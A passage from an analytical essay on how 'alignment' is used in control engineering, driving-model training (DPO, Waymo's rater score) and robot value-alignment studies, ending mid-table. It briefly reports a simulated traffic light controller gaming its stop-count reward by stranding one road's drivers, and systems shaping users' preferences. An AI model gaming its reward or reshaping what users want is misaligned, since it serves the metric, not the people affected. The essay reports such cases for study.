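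The follow-up is mainly about asking for fewer comparisons. One version picks pairs that differ from those already judged and whose answer the current cost function cannot predict. Another generates new runs with the current controller and compares them with runs from other controllers. Both started with 20 judged pairs and added 20 more. El Hasnaouy and colleagues then used 200 starting positions to compare each resulting controller with one trained on 300 pairs. The first version's controller scored better under the formula 101 times and the second's 98 times, so 40 well-chosen comparisons did about as well as 300.

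The real saving would be smaller, because at every round the researchers fitted two cost functions and kept the one whose controller settled faster in trial runs. They acknowledge that in practice a person would have to make this choice too. The 2025 study involved similar hidden work. For each row of the first test, the researchers fitted 20 cost functions and kept the one that best predicted 500 further comparisons. Both studies used a formula instead of a person to answer every question, so neither tested how the methods cope with someone who gets tired or gives inconsistent answers.

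### Teaching a robot its limits

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the engineers' cost function fixed and having people teach the robot a constraint. Their example is a robot waiter. Some diners are comfortable when it comes within a foot or two, while others want it farther away, so no single limit suits everyone.

A person watches the robot and corrects it when it seems to be heading for trouble. The correction only needs to give a direction, such as "left". The constraint is a weighted sum of features, such as functions of the robot's position, and the robot tracks every combination of weights that could still match the constraint the person has in mind. Xie and colleagues assume that corrections point, on average, towards motion the person considers better, and that people intervene before the robot violates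 the constraint. Under these assumptions, each correction rules out some combinations, and the robot continues with weights from near the middle of those that remain.

Each correction removes at least 1/n of the remaining space, where n is the number of weights, so with two weights, ten corrections leave less than a thousandth of the original space. Xie and colleagues prove that the robot finds an acceptable constraint within a number of corrections that they can calculate in advance, if the original space contains one. If it doesn't, the weights move towards the edge of that space, and the engineers can tell from this that they chose the wrong features or range.

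Fifteen students at Arizona State University tested this method. Each made ten attempts at two simulated tasks, guiding a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of attempts at each task, with an average of about 16 corrections per success. They then taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past, by pushing the arm when they disliked its motion. An attempt counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink, and they succeeded in 84% of attempts, with about seven corrections per success.

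The failures came mainly from mistaken corrections, which can rule out the weights the person wants. Even when the robot succeeds, a limit it learns from corrections is reliable only where people had reason to correct it. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the learned limit matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate.

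### An older practice with a newer name

Control engineers were inferring objectives from people long before AI researchers spoke of alignment. In inverse optimal control, an engineer observes behaviour and works out which cost function would make it optimal. From a record of skilled driving, for example, the engineer might infer how the driver weighs speed against smoothness. Rudolf Kalman published *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* in 1964, half a century before Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy for misaligned values. Engineers are still working on the problem. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) and *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) both cite Kalman's paper and a historical review that runs from inverse optimal control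 to inverse reinforcement learning.

Engineers were also tuning controllers by comparison before they described this as alignment. Zhu and colleagues called it "calibration" in 2020, although they already cited the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. Alberto Bemporad co-wrote that study and the later ones on fitting cost functions. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors write that the controller's behaviour "aligns with" human preferences, and mention language models as a common application of the same idea. In 2026 they judge a controller by "its alignment with the collected preferences". Their wording moved closer to that of AI research, while the engineering problem stayed much the same. Other engineers use different terms. In *Human-in-the-loop* (2025), Wang, Xu and Jones use "preference optimization" for a controller that learns from comparisons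 while the machine is running, and they prove that this learning does not make the machine unstable.

Most of these papers don't redefine alignment. They use "aligns with" in its ordinary sense, to describe a controller that does what its operator prefers. Xie and colleagues name their method "alignment" and use the word more narrowly. They align a robot's controller with one user's idea of safe motion, and they count it as a success when the robot completes the task after few corrections. This leaves out whether the user's idea of safety is good for anyone else, and whether the robot stays safe in situations where nobody corrected it.

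Developers judge preference-tuned controllers by a similar standard, which is how often they predict or satisfy one operator's choices. Christiano's question about what a system is trying to do is unusually easy to answer here, because a model predictive controller is designed to minimize its cost function. However, that function may not capture what the operator wants.

### When the system changes what people want

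These methods assume that the operator's preferences exist before the controller acts and that the controller does not change them. Zhu and colleagues treat contradictory answers as possible errors by the person. Xie and colleagues let a user's intent vary, but only within a fixed range. Stenger and colleagues describe ways to follow an objective that changes over time, such as discarding old data, but their examples are changes that the tuning did not cause, such as wear in a machine's parts. If people gradually came to like whatever a machine did, its developers could mistake that for success.

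Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, base a broader account of alignment on this objection. Their example is a recommender system that maximizes immediate enjoyment by offering short, exciting videos. Over time its users may lose patience for anything longer, and the system will then be satisfying a preference it helped create.

In control terms, Kanwal and Tran treat a person's preferences as part of the plant rather than the reference, as if a heater could change the temperature that people in the room wanted. The system's state consists of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs. Each of the AI's actions can change all three, and so can the way its designers present the options.

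Kanwal and Tran build on *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), in which Carroll and colleagues modelled people whose reward functions change, so that the same event can be good under one function and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues showed that existing alignment methods may give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. One cautious remedy is to permit only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that following this rule would often mean doing nothing.

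They propose instead that the system maximize its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five limits they call meta-preferences. It should not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, lead them into situations they would later regret, shift their preferences too far or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. Only the first four limits have formulas; the fifth is described in words.

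The limit on influence restricts how far people's preferences under the system can differ from what they would have been under a baseline. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much a reader likes long articles. Under the baseline it stays at 0.60, and under a recommender it falls to 0.55, 0.50 and then 0.45. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.30, so the recommender would exceed a limit of 0.25 on their sum.

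Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each step, intending to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. With a cap of 0.12, the steady decline above exceeds the cap at the third step, but a sudden drop to 0.50 stays within it if the value falls no further.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, and concede that leaving preferences alone is a poor standard for someone with an addiction. They ran no experiments and leave open how to measure preferences that nobody can observe directly.

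This use widens the meaning of alignment. The standard applies to the AI system together with the way its designers let people interact with it. It still includes satisfying people's preferences, but adds limits on how the system may change them. Success would depend on the whole course of a person's preferences and beliefs. The limits concern the system's effects, so they still leave out what the system is trying to do.

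Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence on people, so not every machine should have to meet this standard. A reactor controller tuned in 49 comparisons probably has little effect on what its operator values, but a recommender system that someone uses every day has many more chances to change what they want.

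## Driving systems trained on human preferences

A controller tuned to preferences usually has to satisfy only one operator, but a car also affects passengers, cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, most of whom have no say in how it drives. Many recent driving systems are "end-to-end", meaning that one neural network takes camera images and a route command and outputs a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Developers first train the network to imitate recorded driving. They then refine it and call some of this refinement "alignment".

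The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., July 2026) sorts refinement methods by the kind of feedback they use. In "preference-based alignment", the network learns from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Often the car could safely follow several trajectories, and the network has to learn which suits the situation best. The definition does not specify who or what judges this, and developers have used formulas, trained raters, other AI models and individual drivers.

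Imitation alone does not teach a driving system which errors are more dangerous. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, stopping two metres later than the human driver did may cause a collision, while stopping two metres earlier is probably harmless. A training method that measures only the distance from the human's path scores the two errors as equally bad.

### From answers to trajectories

To apply DPO to driving, developers replace the user's prompt with the car's observations and use the imitation-trained network as the starting model. The network must also be able to assign a probability to a whole trajectory.

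Driving systems assign probabilities to trajectories in different ways. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) group similar examples of human driving to make a fixed set of 8,192 trajectories, and their network assigns a probability to each. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) use a network that builds trajectories from tokens, as a language model builds sentences. Each token is a small change of position, and the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50% make a trajectory with a probability of 10%.

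The standard that the model is meant to meet changes more than the mathematics. InstructGPT's developers wanted the model to follow the user's intention, which the user had at least partly written down. In the Waymo dataset that many of these researchers use, the only instruction is to go left, right or straight on. It does not cover speed, lane changes or how much room to leave a cyclist, so the standard for those has to come from someone other than the person giving the instruction.

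### Preferences computed from rules

In DriveDPO it comes from a formula. Shang and colleagues use NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes recorded traffic scenes and simulates what would happen if the car followed a proposed trajectory. NAVSIM combines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

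A trajectory that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If it causes a collision, the first factor is 0 and so is the whole score. The two multipliers resemble constraints, while progress, comfort and distance from danger can compensate for one another, though comfort carries less than half the weight of progress.

To make a preference pair, Shang and colleagues draw 1,024 trajectories from the network. The preferred trajectory has the best combination of safety score and closeness to the human driver's path. The rejected one is the closest to the human's path among those with a safety score below 0.3. The network therefore learns to avoid dangerous paths that resemble human driving.

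On NAVSIM's scale of 0 to 100, this raised the average score from 88.8 to 90.0. Simply rejecting the worst candidate gave 89.3. Recorded human driving scores 94.8, losing points almost entirely for making too little progress. A version of the network trained only to imitate people scored 82.5. One trained only on the rules scored 87.2 and caused more collisions than the version trained on both.

No person compared these trajectories. The "preference" is a score that combines a benchmark's safety formula with resemblance to one recorded human driver. This changes the meaning of "alignment", because the system is trained to meet that standard rather than to match people's judgments of the trajectories. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined weighted score cannot capture every risk.

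### Waymo's rater feedback score

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. It contains 4,021 twenty-second recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or furniture lying in the road. For each scene, trained raters looked at the moment when the car had to make a decision, picked three possible five-second trajectories, at least one of them good, and graded each from 0 to 10.

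Every trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient progress. They may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults. Because the raters apply Waymo's marking scheme, their grades may differ from what they would want as passengers or cyclists.

The rater feedback score measures how close a model's trajectory comes to one that the raters liked. The model earns the full grade if it stays within a set tolerance of a graded trajectory, and loses points quickly outside it:

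score = grade × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here e is the model's sideways error or its error along the road, each divided by its tolerance, whichever is larger. At about 40 km/h and above, the tolerances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At walking pace, the tolerances are half as large. The calculation takes the best match among the three graded trajectories at each of the two times, averages the results, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

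Suppose a model's path is 1.2 metres to the side of a trajectory graded 10. After three seconds, e is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. After five seconds, the same error is within the tolerance and earns 10, so the average of the two scores is about 8.2.

Xu, Lin and colleagues introduced the score because the usual measure, average distance from the recorded path, counts only one way of driving as right, while raters may like several. The two measures agree only loosely across the submitted models. The new score checks only two moments, though, and a car that turns the wrong way still gets 4. The published figure is also an average over eleven kinds of scene, as *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains, so better driving around roadworks can offset worse driving around cyclists.

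### When an AI model chooses the better path

VL-DPO replaces the human judge with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input. The driving network proposes 12 trajectories for each scene. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives camera images, a map of each proposal, the car's speed and its route. It is prompted to describe the scene and its risks step by step, and then picks the best trajectory. Pairing this choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 preference pairs per scene, whereas the three trajectories that Waymo's raters graded give three.

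The table shows the results. The last column is the average distance, over five seconds, from the trajectory that the raters liked best.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Distance from best-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| AI-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of best-rated paths | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then AI-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

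Training on the AI-made pairs gave a rater feedback score 0.15 higher than training on the human pairs, but the human pairs gave better results on distance. Gemini supplied more than three times as many pairs per scene as Waymo's raters did, and its pairs compared paths that the network itself had proposed, so the result does not show that Gemini judges driving better than the raters. A fairer test would have people choose among the same 12 paths.

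The trajectories Gemini picked were only slightly better than the network's own. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues found that Gemini's picks scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.23 for the trajectories the network ranked as most likely. Most of the benefit may therefore come from training on many contrasts. Both of the best results also depended on first training the network to imitate the trajectories people had rated highest. Without that step, the AI-made pairs raised the original network's score by only 0.15 and moved its output further from the trajectory raters preferred most.

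VL-DPO automates the production of training examples, but people's grades still determine which version of the system counts as better. The paper illustrates the improvement with a pedestrian who has almost finished crossing the road illegally. The earlier versions hold back, while the final one drives on more efficiently. Raters may well prefer that, since Waymo's marking scheme penalizes needless caution.

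### A score above the "human drivers"

The boldest claim based on Waymo's score concerns MindVLA-U1, a vision-language-action model from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto. *MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model "surpasses experienced human drivers for the first time", scoring 8.20 against their 8.13.

The figure of 8.13 comes from *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), which scored the trajectories that the recorded cars followed. Huang and colleagues list this score as "Human Driver". But according to Xu, Lin and colleagues, the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving, so Waymo's own software probably did some of the "human" driving.

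MindVLA-U1 also had an advantage over the recorded drivers because its developers trained it on the score. In the last stage of training, the network proposed eight trajectories for each scene and learned to favour those that scored above the group's average, with the rater feedback score as the only reward. Waymo has published the raters' grades only for its 479 validation scenes, the same set on which the model scored 8.20. The grades for the test scenes are secret, so researchers must submit their trajectories to have them scored.

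| Model | Validation scenes | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 8.13 | – |
| Poutine, before training on the score | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| Poutine, after | – | 7.99 |
| MindVLA-U1, before training on the score | 7.83 | 7.77 |
| MindVLA-U1, after | 8.20 | 7.87 |

Training on the score raised MindVLA-U1's result by 0.37 on the validation scenes but by only 0.10 on the test. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower test results to a different mix of scenes, since the car should be waiting in 20% of the test scenes but only 8% of the validation scenes. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because before this training the same model scored only 0.06 lower on the test than on validation. The model probably also learned details of the validation grades that do not apply to the test scenes. Researchers can check for this by testing on scenes left out of training, as in *Driving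 Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained on 338 graded scenes and tested on another 100.

On the hidden test, MindVLA-U1 scored below the 7.99 that Rowe and colleagues had reached with Poutine a year earlier. Nobody has published a score for the recorded driving on those scenes, so it is unknown whether either model outscores that driving.

These tests are also all "open-loop", which means that the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, but the car never drives it and nothing in the scene responds. A small steering error cannot build up, and a cyclist cannot swerve because the car came too close. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation. Yang and colleagues advise treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality.

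The score of 8.20 shows that a network can learn to propose paths close to those that trained raters approve of, even in unusual situations. This is a useful result about a proxy measure, but it is weak evidence about human values because the score depends on one company's marking scheme and does not record who benefits from a path or who bears its risk.

### Passing a cyclist

An example shows how much this omission can matter. A car with one passenger is going 50 km/h behind a cyclist doing 20 km/h. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane, and a lorry is close behind. The car can stay in its lane and pass the cyclist with 0.8 metres to spare, move partly over the centre line and pass with 1.5 metres, or brake and wait for the road to clear. The recorded human driver moved partly over the centre line.

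The figures below are invented. Risk means the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, in arbitrary units.

| Path | Strongest acceleration or braking | Average distance from the human's path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.2 m/s² | 0.4 m | 20 | 1 |
| Move over | 1 m/s² | 0.1 m | 6 | 8 |
| Brake and wait | 3 m/s² | 11 m | 2 | 11 |

Staying in lane is most comfortable for the passenger, moving over most resembles human driving, and waiting is safest for the cyclist. All three paths are feasible, so the survey's definition of preference-based alignment covers this kind of choice.

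Suppose developers make DPO pairs by asking three judges, one who cares about comfort, one about resemblance and one about the cyclist. The first two prefer staying in lane to waiting, so they outvote the third two to one. Moving over beats each of the other options by the same margin. The network would learn to rank moving over first, staying in lane second and waiting last. DPO treats the third judge's lost vote as ordinary disagreement, even though it represented the person most likely to get hurt.

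Waymo's score can produce an even odder result, ranking a close pass above a cautious choice that raters marked equally. Suppose raters grade these same three paths and give moving over 10 points. They give staying in lane 8, deducting 2 for a near miss. They also give waiting 8, deducting 1 for braking they consider needless and 1 for slow progress. A model that stays in lane is only 0.7 metres to the side of the path graded 10, within the tolerance of 1 metre, so it receives the full 10. A model that waits is much too far back to match that path, so it gets 8.

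One of Waymo's own examples shows a similar penalty for caution. The best-rated path goes straight on at moderate speed to avoid a cyclist approaching from the left. A model that drove much more slowly lost points. The lower score may be right, since an unexpectedly slow car can also be dangerous, but it does not separate danger to the cyclist from delay to the passenger.

### One driver's style

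Some developers align a car with the habits of a single person. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded several drivers and trained a vision-language-action model to summarize each one's habits as a list of numbers. The model uses this list when it plans, so the same model can accelerate, merge or overtake differently for different people. The driver can also give conversational instructions for the current trip.

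Wang and colleagues tested the system on Bench2Drive, a simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car. According to the survey, it successfully completed 71.6% of the test routes, compared with 30.6% for DriveDPO. These results are closed-loop, meaning that the car's steering affects the situations it faces next, so they are better evidence of driving ability than an open-loop score. In user studies, people could recognize each driver's style in the behaviour generated for that driver.

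This is closer to InstructGPT's standard than DriveDPO is, because the system follows a particular user's wishes. It also makes the conflict between those wishes and other people's interests more obvious. If a driver habitually passes cyclists with 0.8 metres to spare, a car that imitates this habit is well aligned with its owner but endangers cyclists, and recognizability doesn't measure that danger.

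### Li Auto's "superalignment"

In May 2025 Li Auto used the term 超级对齐 ("superalignment") for its driver model. This is also the usual Chinese translation of the name OpenAI gave in 2023 to its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Li Auto applied the term to a different kind of system, a model that drives a car. The term alone does not show what standard Li Auto had in mind or how it would measure success.

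Two research papers with Li Auto co-authors are more specific about methods, though neither defines the company's term. MindVLA-U1 used grades from Waymo's raters as its standard. An earlier paper, *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), aimed to match "diverse driving preferences", and its main example is an aggressive driving style.

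Li and colleagues first collect driving in the chosen style, such as aggressive driving. Their network then proposes several trajectories for each scene, and each receives a higher reward the closer it is to the recorded driver's trajectory, both on average and at the endpoint. An additional training term keeps the network close to its original behaviour to preserve its driving ability, and a filter discards unsuitable trajectories. The planner scored 93.95 on NAVSIM, close to the human score, which suggests that it can still meet the benchmark's basic safety rules.

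The reward measures only distance from the styled trajectory. In this usage, a car that overtakes more aggressively can be better aligned if its driver wanted aggression. Soares and Fallenstein had reserved "aligned" for systems that pursue beneficial goals. Christiano's intent alignment would allow the aggressive car, but only if the system were trying to do what its operator wants.

### How engineers and ethicists already discussed road risk

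Vehicle engineers had a vocabulary for these problems before they borrowed "alignment" from work on language models. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera that works as designed may still miss a cyclist against a low sun. Engineers following the standard look for such weaknesses, reduce the number of known and unknown hazardous situations, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies a similar approach to AI components and covers errors that come from their training data.

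These standards require unreasonable risks to be reduced even if passengers would prefer the riskier journey. Pairwise preferences only rank options, so they don't set a limit on acceptable risk. The standards also depend on human values more than their technical language suggests. ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in the circumstances according to society's moral concepts. Engineers were therefore already comparing a vehicle's behaviour with human values when they assessed its safety.

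In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving addressed who should bear the risk that remains after a limit is set. Its twenty rules put human life above property and animals. If an accident is unavoidable, they forbid a car to choose between victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. They also state that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This last rule applies directly when a car endangers a cyclist to keep its passenger comfortable.

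Later work turned such principles into calculations. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp estimate the risk that each trajectory imposes on each person. Their algorithm accounts for the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, how equally the risk is spread, and who is responsible for it. It also sets a maximum risk that the car should not exceed for anyone.

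These principles can lead to different choices, as the invented figures for the cyclist show. The total risk is 21 for staying in lane, 14 for moving over and 13 for waiting, so a planner that minimizes the total would wait. But waiting exposes the passenger to a risk of 11, whereas moving over exposes nobody to more than 8. A planner that protects the worst-off person would therefore move over, and so would one that spreads risk as equally as possible. A maximum of 15 per person would rule out only staying in lane, and a maximum of 10 would also rule out waiting.

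No formula can decide which of these principles is right, and estimates of risk in real traffic are uncertain. With this approach, though, someone who objects to the car's choice can point to the principle, weight or estimate they disagree with. In a network trained on preference pairs, the same decision depends on thousands of comparisons, and the raters may have balanced the passenger against the cyclist differently each time. Ethicists and safety engineers were doing much of the work that "aligning with human values" suggests, and most driving methods that use the phrase do less of it.

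### A traffic light that takes votes

At least one traffic study on value alignment still addressed the broader question. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) deals with a traffic light instead of a car. It cites both Wiener and Russell and starts from the problem that people's values differ, conflict and change.

One example is a traffic light controller trained to reduce emissions by minimizing the number of times vehicles stop. In simulation, it learned to give one road a permanent green and the other a permanent red. Vehicles on the second road stopped only once because they could never leave, so the controller did what its designers had rewarded but left those drivers stranded.

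Korecki and colleagues train a separate network for each goal a traffic light could pursue, such as fewer stops or shorter waits. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the simulated junction vote for the goal they want the light to pursue for everyone. Each network scores the light's two possible actions, with scores that add up to one, and the votes determine how much each network's scores count.

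Suppose six drivers vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits. The "stops" network gives 0.7 to a green light for the main road and 0.3 to one for the side road. The "waits" network gives 0.1 and 0.9, because cars on the side road have waited a long time. Majority voting uses only the "stops" network, so the main road keeps its green light. Under proportional voting, the main road gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 and the side road gets 0.54, so the light changes. A minority can therefore prevail when the choice matters much more for its goal than for the majority's.

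Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speeds, stops and waits in their simulated junction. The drivers were also simulated and had fixed preferences, but the mix of votes changed as cars came and went. The designers chose the goals that drivers could vote on. Only drivers could vote, so a cyclist or a pedestrian waiting to cross would have had no more say than in DriveDPO.

Even so, this use extends the earlier meaning of "alignment" more than it redefines it, whereas most of the driving methods narrow it. Russell's account of value alignment included self-driving cars from the start, and the researchers apply the same idea to a traffic light. They align the controller of a shared junction with the combined and changing wishes of the people using it, and they measure success by what happens to traffic on both roads. They also keep the question of whose values count, which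 a single score for a "human-preferred" trajectory leaves out.

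## Three uses of alignment in robot learning

Driving researchers mostly use "alignment" to mean training a car's network on someone's preferences. Researchers who train robots from data or practice use the word less consistently. Some use it to mean getting a robot to weigh competing goals the way its human partner does. Others mean getting a robot's reasoning to produce accurate movements, or getting the robot to hit and break fewer things.

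### Learning a teammate's priorities

Most work on value alignment assumes that a team benefits when a robot shares its human partner's values. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with a video game. The player guides a soldier through a town and searches 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports how likely it is that a gunman is inside. A software agent, which the researchers call the robot, then recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Sending the vehicle takes about 15 seconds. Going in without it is faster, but the soldier loses 5 health points if a gunman is there. The player has 25 minutes for the mission and makes the final decision at every site.

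A person's "values" in this study are the weights they give to health and time:

penalty = w × health lost + (1 − w) × time lost

The robot estimates the player's w from the player's choices. It starts with a probability for every possible w and updates these probabilities at each site. The calculation has to allow for trust, because a player who trusts the robot may follow advice that goes against their own priorities. In the researchers' model, trust is the probability that the player simply accepts the recommendation. Otherwise the player decides independently and usually picks the option with the lower expected penalty.

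Suppose trust is 0.6, the chance of a gunman is 50%, and an injury and a delay each count as 10 before weighting. A player with w = 0.7 expects a penalty of 3.5 from going straight in and 3 from sending the vehicle, and when deciding independently sends the vehicle 62% of the time. A player with w = 0.5 expects penalties of 2.5 and 5, and sends it 8% of the time. If the robot recommends going straight in and the player sends the vehicle anyway, the odds that w is 0.7 rather than 0.5 rise about eightfold. If the robot recommends the vehicle and the player agrees, the odds rise only by a factor of about 1.3, so the robot learns much more when a player rejects its advice.

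Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the robot. The first did not learn the player's weights and treated them as identical to its own. The second learned the player's weights and used them to predict the player's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third learned the player's weights and adopted them as its own. Each of 24 students at the University of Michigan played one mission with each version, in varying order, without knowing which version they had. The table gives the averages.

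| Measure | Never learns | Learns but keeps its own weights | Adopts the player's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Players trusted the third version more and found the mission less demanding with it. Learning the weights without adopting them made almost no difference. The researchers measured performance as the health and time left at the end, weighted by the player's stated priorities. The differences in performance were small enough to be due to chance.

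Bhat and colleagues think the screen usually gave players enough information to decide for themselves, whatever the robot recommended. If so, the third version mainly learned to recommend what players would have done anyway. Players may have trusted it because its recommendations matched their own choices, which doesn't mean its advice was better.

The benefit also depended on what the robot knew at the start. In these missions it began with no information about players' priorities. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes the same experiment and another in which 30 students played with a robot that started from the priorities of earlier players. In the second experiment, average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three versions of the robot. The students were less willing to rely on the version that adopted their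 weights (3.7 out of 7) than on the one that never learned (4.3). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adopting version's small adjustments made it seem less predictable.

Matching weights do not guarantee trust either. Bhat and colleagues also ran simulations, in which a mismatch reduced trust mainly when the danger was high. When the simulated person and robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their weights matched. The robot chose the option with the best expected result, but the person judged each recommendation by its actual result, so sending the vehicle looked like a waste of time whenever there was no gunman.

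### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The trust study builds on a formal definition of value alignment from Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but at the start only the human knows what that reward depends on. The robot therefore benefits from learning about the reward, and the human benefits from teaching the robot.

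Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which co-author Russell had proposed earlier, assumes that people act as efficiently as they can while the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out most teaching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

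In one example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples can't tell whether the human's preference is slight or strong. If it considered all preferences equally likely beforehand, it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the human hardly cares which it makes, and it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

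Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot were absent is not always the human's best strategy in this game. They also show that the best strategies can depend only on the current situation and the robot's current estimate of the reward, so the robot doesn't need to remember everything the human has done. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac and colleagues work out a solution in which the human chooses informative actions and the robot interprets them as teaching.

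In the trust study, Bhat and colleagues keep the idea of inferring a person's reward but drop most of the game. Their robot interprets players' choices as reactions to its advice, not as attempts to teach it. In the game, the human's reward is correct by definition, but Bhat and colleagues give the human and the robot separate weights and treat neither set as correct, because a person's priorities may not be the best ones for the team's task.

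The researchers therefore align the weights behind a robot's recommendations with one person's balance between health and time. They judge success by trust, agreement and workload as well as performance. They build on a definition from Russell's group, so their usage continues the earlier meaning of value alignment, but it narrows that meaning to one trade-off made by one person. It is closest to task reliability among the three senses that Jha and colleagues distinguish, although the user sets the standard instead of the developer. It leaves out whether the user's priorities are acceptable to anyone else, even though in a real search the person who goes inside may not be the one who decided that speed matters more than safety.

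### Matching reasoning to movement

Researchers who combine images, text and movement in one model also use "alignment" to mean making the different kinds of data correspond, a sense that does not involve human values. *VLSA* (2025), a paper on robot safety, lists "multimodal alignment" among the recent advances in vision-language-action models. Kim, Park and colleagues use the word in much the same way in *RoboAlign* (2026).

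A common way to build a robot controller is to take a language model that accepts images and add a component that produces movements. Developers often try to improve the controller by first training the language model to answer questions about robots and their surroundings. Kim and colleagues found that this can backfire. Of the models they compared, RoboBrain 2.0 had the best reasoning scores but produced the worst controller. They attribute this to a gap between language and movement, since a model can correctly describe how to pick up a cup without representing the details a gripper needs.

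The RoboAlign training method has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 2.28 million examples, including questions about images, worked reasoning and 400,000 recorded robot movements. The researchers compress each short movement into a sequence of tokens. In the second stage, the model trains on 12,800 movement examples. It makes five attempts at each one, writing out its reasoning before giving the movement. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

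The reward is the average of two parts. One is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. The other is the share of the recorded movement that the model reproduces before its first mistake. If the recording has eight tokens, a correctly formatted answer that gets the first six right and the seventh wrong earns (1 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.88. If the first token is wrong and the other seven are right, the second part is 0 and the reward is 0.5. A different movement that would also pick up the cup can score just as badly. The reward also does not depend on whether the reasoning is true, so training favours any reasoning that tends to precede a matching movement.

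To test the result, Kim and colleagues froze the language model, attached a new movement component and trained only that component on each test's data. The table compares the original model, the model after the first stage and the model after both stages. In CALVIN, one of the two simulated tests, the robot must complete up to five instructions in a row.

| Test | Original model | After first stage | After both stages |
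|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulation), success rate | 73.9% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
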